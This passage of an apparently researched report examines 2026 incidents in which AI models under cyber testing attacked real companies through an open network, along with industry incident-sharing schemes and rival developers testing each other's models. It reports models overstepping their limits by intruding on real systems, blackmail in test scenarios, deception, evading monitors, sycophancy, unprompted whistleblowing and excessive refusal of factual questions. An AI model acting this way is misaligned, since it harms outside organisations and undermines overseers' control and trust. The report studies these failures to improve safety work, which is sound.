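| Google, Gemini | May | Yes, directly in one intrusion and through web searches in two |
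| OpenAI, unnamed model | Not given | Yes |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Not given | Not reported |

Two faults seem to have combined. Every case involved the open connection, and in some the matching name also led the models to a real site. A better name would not have prevented the incidents involving Mythos 5 or the research model. Closing the connection would probably have prevented every incident in the table, and Anthropic says the same about its own four.

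It is less clear why the connection was open. OpenAI and Meta blame a misconfiguration. Anthropic uses the same word but also mentions a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular. Irregular calls the access unintentional but argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, and it plans to agree more clearly with customers on each test's setup. These explanations call for different remedies. An automatic check before each run could catch a network left open by accident. But if Irregular meant a test to have internet access and the customer thought otherwise, the network could pass that check and the model would still get false instructions.

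The open connection does not fully explain what the models did either. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It revised that view in September, after its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, changing the evidence it saw. The model stopped only when they gave it unambiguous proof that it was on the real internet. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

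According to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Google, by contrast, does not regard Gemini's behaviour as misalignment and points out that the model stopped once it identified the companies as real. This might mean that separately trained models provide some independent protection when a shared test environment fails, but three cases are weak evidence. Anthropic's research model also stopped, but it continued the attack most of the time when Anthropic reran it from points in its transcript.

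Critics of Irregular's account complained that outsiders could check very little of it. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* pointed out that the account used phrases such as "a handful" instead of giving a total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

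The developers' own figures add up to about nine organisations, but the actual number is unclear. The total leaves out the owners of the other systems that ran Mythos 5's package, and it may count some organisations more than once, because Irregular says that different models attacked the same domain. Irregular also wrote that it had timed its account to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google's case did not become public until five weeks later.

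### Proposed remedies

Irregular proposes to recheck every test before each run, partly to see whether a fictional name has come to match a real one. Woodward noted that the company had given three explanations for the original clash: its staff made an oversight, the domain was obscure, and new domains can appear after engineers design a test. In his view, rechecking directly addresses only the last. That is slightly harsh, since a second check might find a domain that the first one missed. But another check of the same kind would probably still miss a domain that was too obscure for the first.

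Irregular also promises stronger containment, better monitoring, more manual review and an internal team to challenge its assumptions, and it plans a white paper on safe testing. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* noted that the company gave few details about how it fixed the original problem.

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them under new conditions. As Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has now asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to several measures:

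- Keep the test environment off the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Confirm that the task has a solution in principle, because a model that cannot reach its target often looks for another way to finish.
- State what is in and out of scope as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet". A statement that the model has no access may turn out to be false.
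- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as the test runs, and end the run if it goes out of scope.

With these measures, a network left open by mistake should no longer be enough to cause an intrusion. The monitors still need care, because a model's reasoning can mislead them, as Mythos 5's did. Anthropic reports that the newer monitors it built to block such actions catch them reliably.

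SC Media's commentary proposes changing testing contracts, most of which require a tester to notify a customer only of problems in that customer's own tests. Under the proposal, the tester would also have to report a serious fault in any environment that the customer's runs had used, even if the fault was found during someone else's test. The tester would keep a dated record of each run, including the network access it actually had, and customers could ask which of their past runs a fault had affected.

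The duty to notify would probably have made little difference to OpenAI, which heard from Irregular two days after Anthropic reported the fault. The records could have helped more, because Anthropic had to search transcripts for signs of internet access, and its first search missed the January intrusion. An accurate list of runs with an open connection would have pointed to it straight away. Neither measure would have made Google's case public sooner, because both give information only to customers.

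### What sharing a contractor changed

The four developers pooled test environments and the expertise needed to build them by hiring the same company, Irregular. They kept their models separate, and each decided for itself what to investigate and publish. Anthropic could therefore search its own transcripts without waiting for Irregular, and it found a fault that Irregular had overlooked. But separate ownership did not prevent the intrusions, because the developers all trusted Irregular to keep the networks closed. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the first intrusion, and OpenAI and Meta learned of theirs from Irregular.

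Information moved quickly once Anthropic started looking. OpenAI's public disclosure of the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic's search, and Irregular passed the resulting warning to its other customers. OpenAI learned of its own incident involving Irregular eight days after that disclosure. The shared contractor had spread the fault, but it could also warn the affected developers directly, and closing the connection at one company protected all of them. However, the warning depended on OpenAI's decision to publish an embarrassing failure. Incident-reporting schemes aim to make such warnings more routine.

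One contractor's fault affected four developers, but this does not show that sharing a contractor made intrusions more likely. Four separate contractors, each as reliable as Irregular, would have had four chances to leave a network open. As with the correlated failures of developers discussed earlier, a shared contractor's faults affect more developers at once but occur less often. Sharing a contractor could therefore have reduced the chance of any incident for the organisations that the models attacked.

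A flaw in what a shared contractor's tests measure is a greater danger than the open connection. If Irregular's scenarios consistently underestimated a dangerous ability, all four developers could release models based on the same mistaken result. Anthropic could find evidence of the open connection in the transcripts once it knew what to look for. But a test that was too easy to pass might leave nothing unusual there, and the developers would need a different test, built by somebody else, to discover the mistake.

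## Sharing vulnerabilities and incidents between companies

OpenAI learned about the open connection in its tests because Anthropic had hired the same contractor. Developers that don't share a contractor need another way to warn each other. Six large companies have had one since 2025 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. A much wider group proposed a second scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), in August 2026, but it does not seem to have started.

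### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Forum in 2023. In March 2025 it announced, in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, that all its member firms had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names the members taking part as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three categories of information:

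- Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the training data.
- Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. Members can share who is attacking and how.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

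Under the terms announced in 2025, only member firms may receive this information, and they may use it only for safety and security. The 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, including detecting attacks, testing models, strengthening safeguards and producing training data to close known safety gaps. The Forum also worked out legal terms to protect members' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors.

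In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests in biology or cybersecurity that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member firms.

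Outsiders can check almost none of this. The Forum has not said how many warnings its members exchanged, who sent them or how quickly the recipients acted, and it gives no example of an attack that a warning stopped. The text of the agreement does not appear to be public. Since sharing is voluntary, a member could presumably read everyone else's warnings without contributing any.

The participants also don't include xAI, the French company Mistral or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. If all six members fix a jailbreak, it may still work on a model from one of these companies, and somebody who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will comply. The Forum plans to try sharing information with frontier developers outside its membership.

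The three categories may be too narrow for some accidents. A badly configured network, for example, is not clearly a flaw in a model, a threat to one or a dangerous capability. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Forum, but the known warning about the open test networks reached the other three through Irregular. According to the Forum's slides for a May 2026 workshop, it also takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, published the slides under the same title as the brief.

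In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were also sharing information through the Forum to detect unauthorised distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on their models' answers. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. According to an anonymous source, US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year. The developers also consider it a safety concern because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards.

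In this case the companies are the victims, and sharing protects their profits as well as the public. Their sharing is therefore weak evidence that they would disclose information about their own failures. According to the same report, uncertainty about antitrust law limited what they exchanged even here.

The Forum's members have shared knowledge of attacks and dangerous capabilities, along with some guidance and test data. Each still builds its own models and safeguards and decides for itself how to respond to a warning. The only public evidence of a benefit is the Forum's own account. No shared failure is known, but every company that relies on the common test data could miss a danger the data doesn't cover.

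### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

SAFE would cover the kind of accident that doesn't fit well into the Forum's categories. The Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft of SAFE on 4 August 2026. The chipmaker Nvidia had launched the alliance on 27 July, six days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting.

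Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes what members would have to report. They would file a report whenever an AI system did one of the following:

- accessed or exploited another organisation's system without authorisation;
- breached confidential information;
- kept probing a live system after its operator suspected that the activity was unauthorised.

Members would also report certain near misses and preserve the evidence, including prompts, the tools the AI system used, and its permissions and credentials. The draft says that believing an environment was simulated "does not remove the duty to report it". This duty would have covered the incidents at Irregular, where several models mistook real systems for part of the exercise.

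The deadlines below come from Axios and Cybersecurity Dive.

| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Give an update on how it has fixed the problem |

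Anthropic's first disclosure in July would have met the 30-day deadline, because it came six days after the company identified the incidents. Google's would probably have missed it by several weeks, although the words "where appropriate" might have exempted Google. No deadline would have helped with the January intrusion until somebody noticed it.

SAFE would analyse the reports for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says that no single vendor or part of the industry should control the findings. Government agencies could take part only as observers. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, took over governance of the whole alliance from Nvidia in September.

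The draft offers no legal protection to companies that report. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, an unsigned commentary, quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". The commentary warns that a company's opponents in a lawsuit could demand the detailed records that SAFE asks the company to preserve.

SAFE also lacks the companies whose incidents prompted it. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported in October that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were not members. Microsoft belongs to both the alliance and the Forum, and Amazon has contributed software to the alliance. When Tech.eu asked why OpenAI was missing, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, said hundreds of companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them, but he did not say whether OpenAI was one of them.

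In early September the alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still presented SAFE as a request for comments, and there was no sign of a launch by late November. The alliance's members have contributed security software to it, but SAFE has no known incident reports to learn from, so it has not yet shown any benefit or any failure shared between companies.

Two bills introduced in the US Senate on 21 July 2026 have names that are easily confused with SAFE. The SAFE AI Act, listed in AIP's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026* (2026), would ban the federal government from using certain AI models and is unrelated to the exchange. The bill in AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) concerns tracking AI incidents, but it is proposed legislation, not a voluntary industry scheme like SAFE.

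### The aviation model

SAFE is modeled on the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which pilots and other aviation workers use to report mistakes and near misses that might otherwise stay hidden. Three features of the system make reporting safer for them.

TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* explains that aviation incident reports go to a neutral operator, the space agency NASA, instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and can punish pilots. NASA removes identifying details before anyone else sees a report. The FAA also waives penalties for people who file qualifying reports, but only for unintentional violations, and not for crimes or accidents.

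TinyFish says the system has received more than a million reports and that no reporter's identity has ever leaked. Both claims warrant some caution because the commentary is unsigned. The number of reports measures people's willingness to use the system, not how many accidents it prevented.

| Feature | Aviation system | Forum agreement | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individual aviation workers | Six companies | Companies and other organisations that join |
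| Who receives the reports | NASA, which does not regulate airlines | Other members, through their own industry body | SAFE, under neutral governance that is still only proposed |
| Are names removed? | Yes | Not stated publicly | Only from shared findings |
| Protection for those who report | Limited waiver of penalties | Terms on intellectual property and antitrust | None |

Copying the missing features would not reproduce the aviation system. A pilot mainly fears losing a licence, and the FAA can remove that fear because it issues the licences. An AI developer also fears lawsuits, lost customers and bad publicity, which a regulator's waiver would not prevent.

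Anonymity is also harder to preserve in AI because there are only a few frontier developers, and details such as a model's abilities or the software around it could identify one of them. In aviation, thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so a report without a name reveals little about who wrote it. In any case, SAFE would ask the company to publish its own account within 30 days, so its name would often become public.

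Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, compared the software that runs an AI agent to a flight recorder when he described SAFE to Axios. His comparison mixes two parts of aviation safety. Flight recorders mainly serve accident investigations, whereas the aviation reporting system relies on accounts that people choose to write. SAFE would ask for the kind of evidence a flight recorder provides, without the legal protection that encourages pilots to write those accounts.

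Aviation's system is one of several possible designs. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine cases from safety-critical industries and identifies seven design choices. These include whether reporting is mandatory, whether reporters are anonymous, whether near misses count and what happens after a report. An AI scheme could require reports of serious incidents and keep a separate voluntary channel for near misses. The Forum recommends a similar division and warns that companies will share less voluntarily if doing so exposes them to mandatory reporting.

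Aviation also protects individuals, whereas the Forum and SAFE are mainly for organisations. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would create a confidential channel open to both developers and the public. *Congress moves at tech pace: the FRONTIER Act*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the bill does not protect whistleblowers, so an employee who used the channel could lose their job.

Researchers outside the companies face a similar problem. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) argues that many flaws go unreported because these researchers lack legal protection and have no good way to pass on what they find. It proposes a standard report form, legal terms that protect good-faith research, and a central organisation to coordinate reports among everyone concerned.

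### Why companies hold back

A company that reports its own near miss bears most of the downsides, while many of the benefits go to its competitors. If nobody was harmed and the company keeps quiet, outsiders are unlikely to find out. Yet the security consultant Jacob Krell, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable ones that SAFE would collect.

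SAFE's supporters expect companies to take part anyway, because cybersecurity firms already exchange information about attacks. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But those firms are usually reporting what somebody else did, whereas a company in SAFE would often be reporting that its own AI system had attacked another organisation, which is much more likely to lead to a lawsuit.

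Public disclosures so far have been slow and incomplete. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that Manifold Security, which sells AI security, counted 59 incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and only 12% with the exact model and version.

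These 70 days include any time before the company noticed the incident, so they do not measure deliberate delay alone. The count also leaves out incidents that never became public, including any that companies concealed.

Companies can be slow to report an incident even after they discover it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on an Australian government health statistics portal. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, OpenAI identified the breach in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, admitted that it should have been much faster.

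Lehane promised to alert affected organisations in Singapore as soon as OpenAI was confident that an incident had occurred, but he did not commit to a deadline. He said some governments want to hear immediately, while others want a thorough analysis first. SAFE's staged deadlines are a reasonable compromise because a company could send a short warning within days and explain the cause later.

### Singapore's proposed pilot

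Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed international incident reporting on 28 October 2026, at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, he suggested starting with a small group of willing countries and other parties. They would first agree on common categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely. He too cited aviation as the model.

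The pilot could draw on sources that the Forum does not reach. Wong noted that most information about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also see serious failures and near misses. A hospital or bank might report an incident that the developer missed or preferred not to mention. Outsiders could then compare these reports with the developer's own account.

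Wong's proposal does not specify who would hold the reports or whether the people or companies that filed them would have legal protection. Legal protection would be harder to provide across several countries, because a promise of immunity in one need not bind a regulator or court in another. Common categories would still help, since two countries cannot easily tell that they have seen the same failure if they describe it differently. In November, ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reported that participants in a US government workshop had also recommended common reporting formats and consistent terms.

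### The danger of leaks

Shared information can also reach attackers. A collection of working jailbreaks is valuable to them, and every additional organisation that holds a copy gives them another place to steal it from. If seven organisations each had an independent 2% chance of losing the collection in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 13%. SAFE's records could be even more sensitive, because they might include credentials and a step-by-step account of a successful intrusion.

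Warning more companies therefore conflicts with keeping the information secret. Admitting xAI to the Forum's agreement would protect more users from known jailbreaks but would also add another possible source of leaks. Members could reduce the risk of leaks by sending each company only what concerns its own models, or by describing a type of attack without a working example, which would give recipients less to test.

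Secrecy may also protect less than it used to. Help Net Security's *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (2026) reports that several researchers often find the same bug on the same day when they use AI tools to search the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The kernel's maintainers therefore assume that keeping such a bug private "would protect nobody". They publish the fix and a description of the bug but keep the code that triggers it private.

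AI developers could follow the same rule for flaws they can fix quickly. It suits jailbreaks less well, because a patch can close a kernel bug, whereas a developer may be able to block only some versions of a jailbreak. A public description could then help attackers find the versions that still work. The simultaneous discoveries also suggest that researchers whose tools find the same bugs at the same time may be missing some of the same bugs.

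### Sharing findings and sharing fixes

A company that receives a warning loses little independence, because it can test the warning on its own models and investigate the cause in its own way. If the warning is wrong or does not apply to those models, the company will probably find this out from the test.

Companies that adopt a common fix also adopt its mistakes, whether it is a filter, a detection rule, a network configuration or a safety test. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, meant to help it detect new attacks, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The customers had separate owners and networks, but they had all installed the same update.

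Suppose three developers hear about a new type of jailbreak, and an attacker then tries a variant of it. If each developer builds its own filter, each filter has an independent 20% chance of letting the variant through. If they all use one common filter, that chance is 10%. In a third arrangement, each developer uses both the common filter and its own, and all the filters fail independently. These numbers are illustrative.

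| Arrangement | Variant defeats at least one developer | Variant defeats all three |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| One common filter | 10% | 10% |
| Common filter plus separate filters | 4.9% | 0.08% |

The common filter is much better than separate ones if one unprotected model is enough to cause harm, but worse if the developers need at least one defence to work. Using both gives the best result on either measure. That advantage disappears if developers stop maintaining their own filters once they have the common one, which they may be tempted to do to save money.

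Both the Forum and SAFE mix findings with fixes. The Forum's members exchange findings such as jailbreaks, along with safety protocols and test datasets. SAFE would notify organisations about incidents, and the Linux Foundation says SAFE might also publish reusable tests, detection rules and reference configurations. The wider alliance already distributes common tools, including Garak, Nvidia's program for finding weaknesses in language models. Developers that relied on Garak alone would all miss the weaknesses it fails to detect.

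The alliance recognises part of this problem. In its launch announcement, it called for defensive tools that work across many vendors "without creating single points of failure". But a flaw in a shared tool can affect every vendor that uses it. Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research firm IDC, also questioned how anyone would validate open-source code from so many contributors.

Sharing findings can also lead members to adopt the same fix. If every member trains its models to resist the same jailbreaks, the models may all become good at blocking those prompts but remain vulnerable to the same new ones. This could happen even if no one shares a filter, because the Forum's rules let members use shared information to produce training data. Developers could reduce the risk by reserving some of their own jailbreaks for testing instead of training on them.

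Warnings can also lead developers to search too narrowly. After the Irregular incidents, developers had good reason to search their records for signs of internet access. If they looked for nothing else, they could all have missed a different kind of failure.

After some AI agent failures, a company can do little but warn others. Krell notes that when a model uses access it should not have reached, there may be no patch to install and no signature to detect. Participants in the US government workshop pointed out that an agent may also behave differently when someone repeats the same situation. A company may therefore fail to reproduce a rival's incident even though its own model could cause a similar one, so a failed attempt is not a good reason to dismiss the warning.

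When a common fix is worthwhile, its wording affects how independent the companies remain. According to THE Journal, SAFE's draft suggests blocking network connections by default, listing the targets that a model may attack and having someone check the isolation independently. Each company can choose how to implement these controls. If SAFE instead published one configuration file and one program to check it, companies would save more work, but a mistake in either could leave all their test networks open at once.

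## Developers testing each other's models

The Forum and SAFE share information about known failures. A developer can also invite a rival to look for new ones. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. Government institutes in several countries have also tested models jointly, and their results show how much a score depends on the tester.

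### The exercise of summer 2025

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) describes its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran the same tests on its own models. The Claude models, o3 and o4-mini can reason in writing before they answer, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer directly.

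All six models were already public. Each company used the other's public API, the interface outside programmers use to send requests to a model, so neither had to hand over its weights. Both relaxed some of the filters outside the model that would have blocked the tests. The results therefore describe the models alone, not ChatGPT or the Claude app with all their safeguards.

Anthropic's main tool was an automated auditor, a Claude model that invented situations and played the user in long conversations with the model under test. Another Claude model scored the conversations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack, if the auditor's opening instructions encouraged it. A direct request was usually enough. Opus 4 sometimes did the same but only under more elaborate pretexts, while Sonnet 4 and o3 were more cautious. Every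 model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially likely to encourage a simulated user's delusions.

OpenAI tested whether the Claude models would resist jailbreaks, avoid inventing facts, behave honestly under pressure, and follow a business's instructions when a user tried to override them. The models did very well at following the business's instructions, but they scored below o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. They were most vulnerable to harmful requests reworded as questions about the past.

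| Tester | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fictional scenarios that tempt a model into blackmail | o3 did it in 9% of runs, o4-mini in 1% |
| Anthropic | Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | o3 about 4%, Sonnet 4 under 1% |
| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| OpenAI | Factual questions without web search | Claude models declined to answer up to 70% |
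| OpenAI | 13 scenarios that tempt a model to deceive, 100 runs each | Almost no difference between the two companies |

Anthropic found no model from either company "egregiously misaligned", and it judged that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better. Both companies warned against exact comparisons because each knew its own models better and had made few changes to its tests. They also stressed that the scenarios were artificial and deliberately difficult, so the percentages do not measure how often the models misbehave in ordinary use.

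### What the outside tester added

Neither company listed the problems it had learned about only from the other, so the gain is hard to measure. OpenAI says that Anthropic's findings generally matched its own existing research priorities. It singled out the value of tests in areas it did not prioritise, including whistleblowing, in which a model reports apparent wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative.

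Anthropic first saw whistleblowing in Claude, then found occasional cases in every OpenAI model it tested. In one simulation, GPT-4.1 ran part of a city's water supply during a drought and emailed journalists about unfair rationing, though nobody had told it to. This behaviour could do real damage if a model misread the evidence. Anthropic thought to look for it only because it had seen it in its own models, which is a good reason for a developer to use a rival's tests as well as its own.

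OpenAI's tests in turn revealed a drawback of Claude's caution. Claude gave few false answers because it declined so many factual questions, but on one test its ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same as o3's. OpenAI also found Opus 4's written reasoning harder to monitor than o3's. When o3 was about to lie, it usually wrote that openly, whereas Opus 4 often deceived without using such explicit language. Bowman and colleagues say OpenAI's results gave Anthropic new evidence and helped it learn about its models' limitations.

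Both companies reported better behaviour in their next models, but this is weak evidence that the exercise helped. OpenAI had probably done most of the work on GPT-5 before the tests ended, since it launched the model about a month later, in early August.

### How the testers affected the results

The test setup caused some of the differences between the models' results. Anthropic had built its software for Claude, and had OpenAI's models use tools by writing commands in plain text instead of through OpenAI's own mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all transcripts, often by saying they would use a tool and then stopping.

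A rival's unfamiliar software matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, where it can make a model look safer than it is. In one test, a model had to complete an ordinary task while carrying out a harmful one without alerting a monitor. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to their own test software, which did not preserve the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between turns.

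OpenAI's jailbreak test had the opposite problem. Its automatic grader recognised blunt refusals but often marked tactful redirections as failures, and this error was more common with Claude. OpenAI's staff read many of the transcripts and concluded that grader errors explained most of the apparent gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models. Without that manual check, OpenAI would have published a misleading score for a competitor's model.

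A developer's tests can also favour a rival's model. OpenAI's staff wrote some test conversations by searching for weaknesses in particular OpenAI models, then replayed them word for word to Claude. Claude did better than OpenAI's models, as OpenAI expected. Anthropic likewise designed its blackmail scenarios around known problems in Claude. A model that passes a rival's tests may simply have different weaknesses from the rival's models.

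Access was uneven too. OpenAI could quote Claude's written reasoning, but Anthropic had to leave out every test that needed a model's private reasoning. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it did not work with the API that Anthropic's software supported best.

### What both companies could have missed

Mutual testing found sycophancy in both companies' models, which shows that it can expose a shared flaw if one company has a test for it. The greater danger is a flaw that neither company thinks to look for. The experiments on correlated errors suggest that companies with similar training methods may well share such blind spots.

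A rival's tests can be well worth having and still miss most of the dangers that a developer's own tests missed, because there may be some that neither company would think to look for. As an invented example, suppose a developer's tests miss 20 out of 100 dangers. If a rival's tests would catch 70% of those, six would remain. But if neither company would think to look for ten of the 20, the rival's tests could catch only 70% of the other ten, and 13 would remain.

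Both companies also relied heavily on simulated situations. OpenAI found passages in which Opus 4 and o3 wrote that they might be in a test. A model that behaved well only when it suspected it was being tested could pass both companies' tests, and exchanging testers would not reveal this. Neither company describes testing whether a model would mistake a real target for a simulated one, as models from both companies did on Irregular's networks in 2026.

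Automatic judges are another possible source of shared error. Anthropic used Claude as auditor, simulated user and judge. The judge normally did not know which model it was scoring, but Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models similar to themselves, and this bias does not depend on knowing a model's name. Claude still gave o3 better scores than Anthropic's own models on several measures, so any such bias did not decide every result.

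In this exercise, the companies pooled their tests and findings but kept their models, training and release decisions separate. Each company gained some evidence that it says was useful. The exercise exposed no failure caused by the cooperation. The main risk was that both companies would overestimate how strong the evidence was when a model passed two similar sets of tests.

### The same model in the hands of three institutes

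When two companies test different things, their results cannot show how much a test's result depends on who runs it. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) describes an exercise that comes closer to showing this. In October and November 2024, institutes from Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. All three used a set of school mathematics problems and a reading test that included unanswerable questions. The US institute also tested the model in 14 languages.

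| Institute | Mathematics, % correct | Reading, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The F1 score combines how much of an answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it contains. The British and American institutes each reported a margin of error below half a point for this score, so chance does not explain a gap of more than nine points.

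The two sets of differences had different causes. In mathematics, the institutes compared their code and transcripts and traced the disagreement to how their programs extracted the model's answers and how much they let the model write. Singapore's score rose by more than six points after they fixed this. If Singapore had been the only tester, the mistake could easily have gone unnoticed.

The reading scores differed because the US institute told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two gave basic instructions. Nobody had made a mistake. If a safety rule applied to any model that scored 80 or more on some dangerous ability, a gap like this one would mean that the rule applied based on one institute's score but not the others'. The highest properly obtained score is a better measure of the danger than the average, because a determined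 attacker would also look for the instructions that work best.

The later exercises covered more ground but gave less chance to compare testers. The second, in February 2025, included a cybersecurity strand. It also examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues report in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) that Singapore ran all the tests for the ten languages on its own platform. The other institutes mainly contributed language expertise and analysis. An error in Singapore's software could therefore have affected every language.

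*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, from July 2025, which tested AI agents. In Singapore's part, agents faced tasks involving fraud or sensitive information in nine languages. Depending on the language, one model behaved safely in about 33% to 57% of tasks and the other in 14% to 35%. But the two AI judges disagreed with human markers in 15% to 41% of cases, and were usually more lenient. People also disagreed with each other, for example about whether sending a patient's details to a doctor was safe.

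The British, European Union and Australian institutes ran the hacking tests. They changed settings such as the wording of the instructions and the available tools. Most of these changes made little difference to the two models' success, while the choice of test set mattered much more. This is somewhat reassuring after the pilot, but the tests covered only two models and a few changes.

The institutes found faults in the tests. A keyword search found signs of problems in the test environment, such as missing files, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. These problems did not necessarily cause the failures, because the models could still have solved the tasks another way. In one task, however, the instructions named the wrong file, which made four out of ten attempts fail. Three institutes using that task would all have had the same error, no matter how independent their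 staff were.

The institutes pooled tasks, languages and software, but each could vary the method. The best evidence that this helped is the mathematics error they found by comparing separate results. The misnamed file is a small example of a shared failure. A larger one is possible in languages such as Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, where the shared AI judges were least reliable.

### Testing rivals before release

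There has been little direct follow-up. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published a second exchange, and no other pair of frontier developers is known to have published an exchange in 2026. Adan and colleagues found no fourth exercise by the institutes' network. Two of its members, the Singapore and Korea institutes, continued on a smaller scale. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes their tests of whether agents leak data during 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee's accounts.

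In September 2026 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested that rivals test one another's models before release. This would go much further than the 2025 exercise, which covered models that millions of people were already using. A serious finding before release could prevent harm but also delay the developer's launch, so both sides would have much more at stake.

A competitor has a commercial motive to exaggerate faults, though there was no visible sign of this in 2025. Anthropic praised o3, and OpenAI corrected a grading error that had made Claude look worse. The companies also exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. However, neither could have delayed the other's product. If a rival's test results could stop a launch, the developer would need the right to see the transcripts and have someone else repeat the test.

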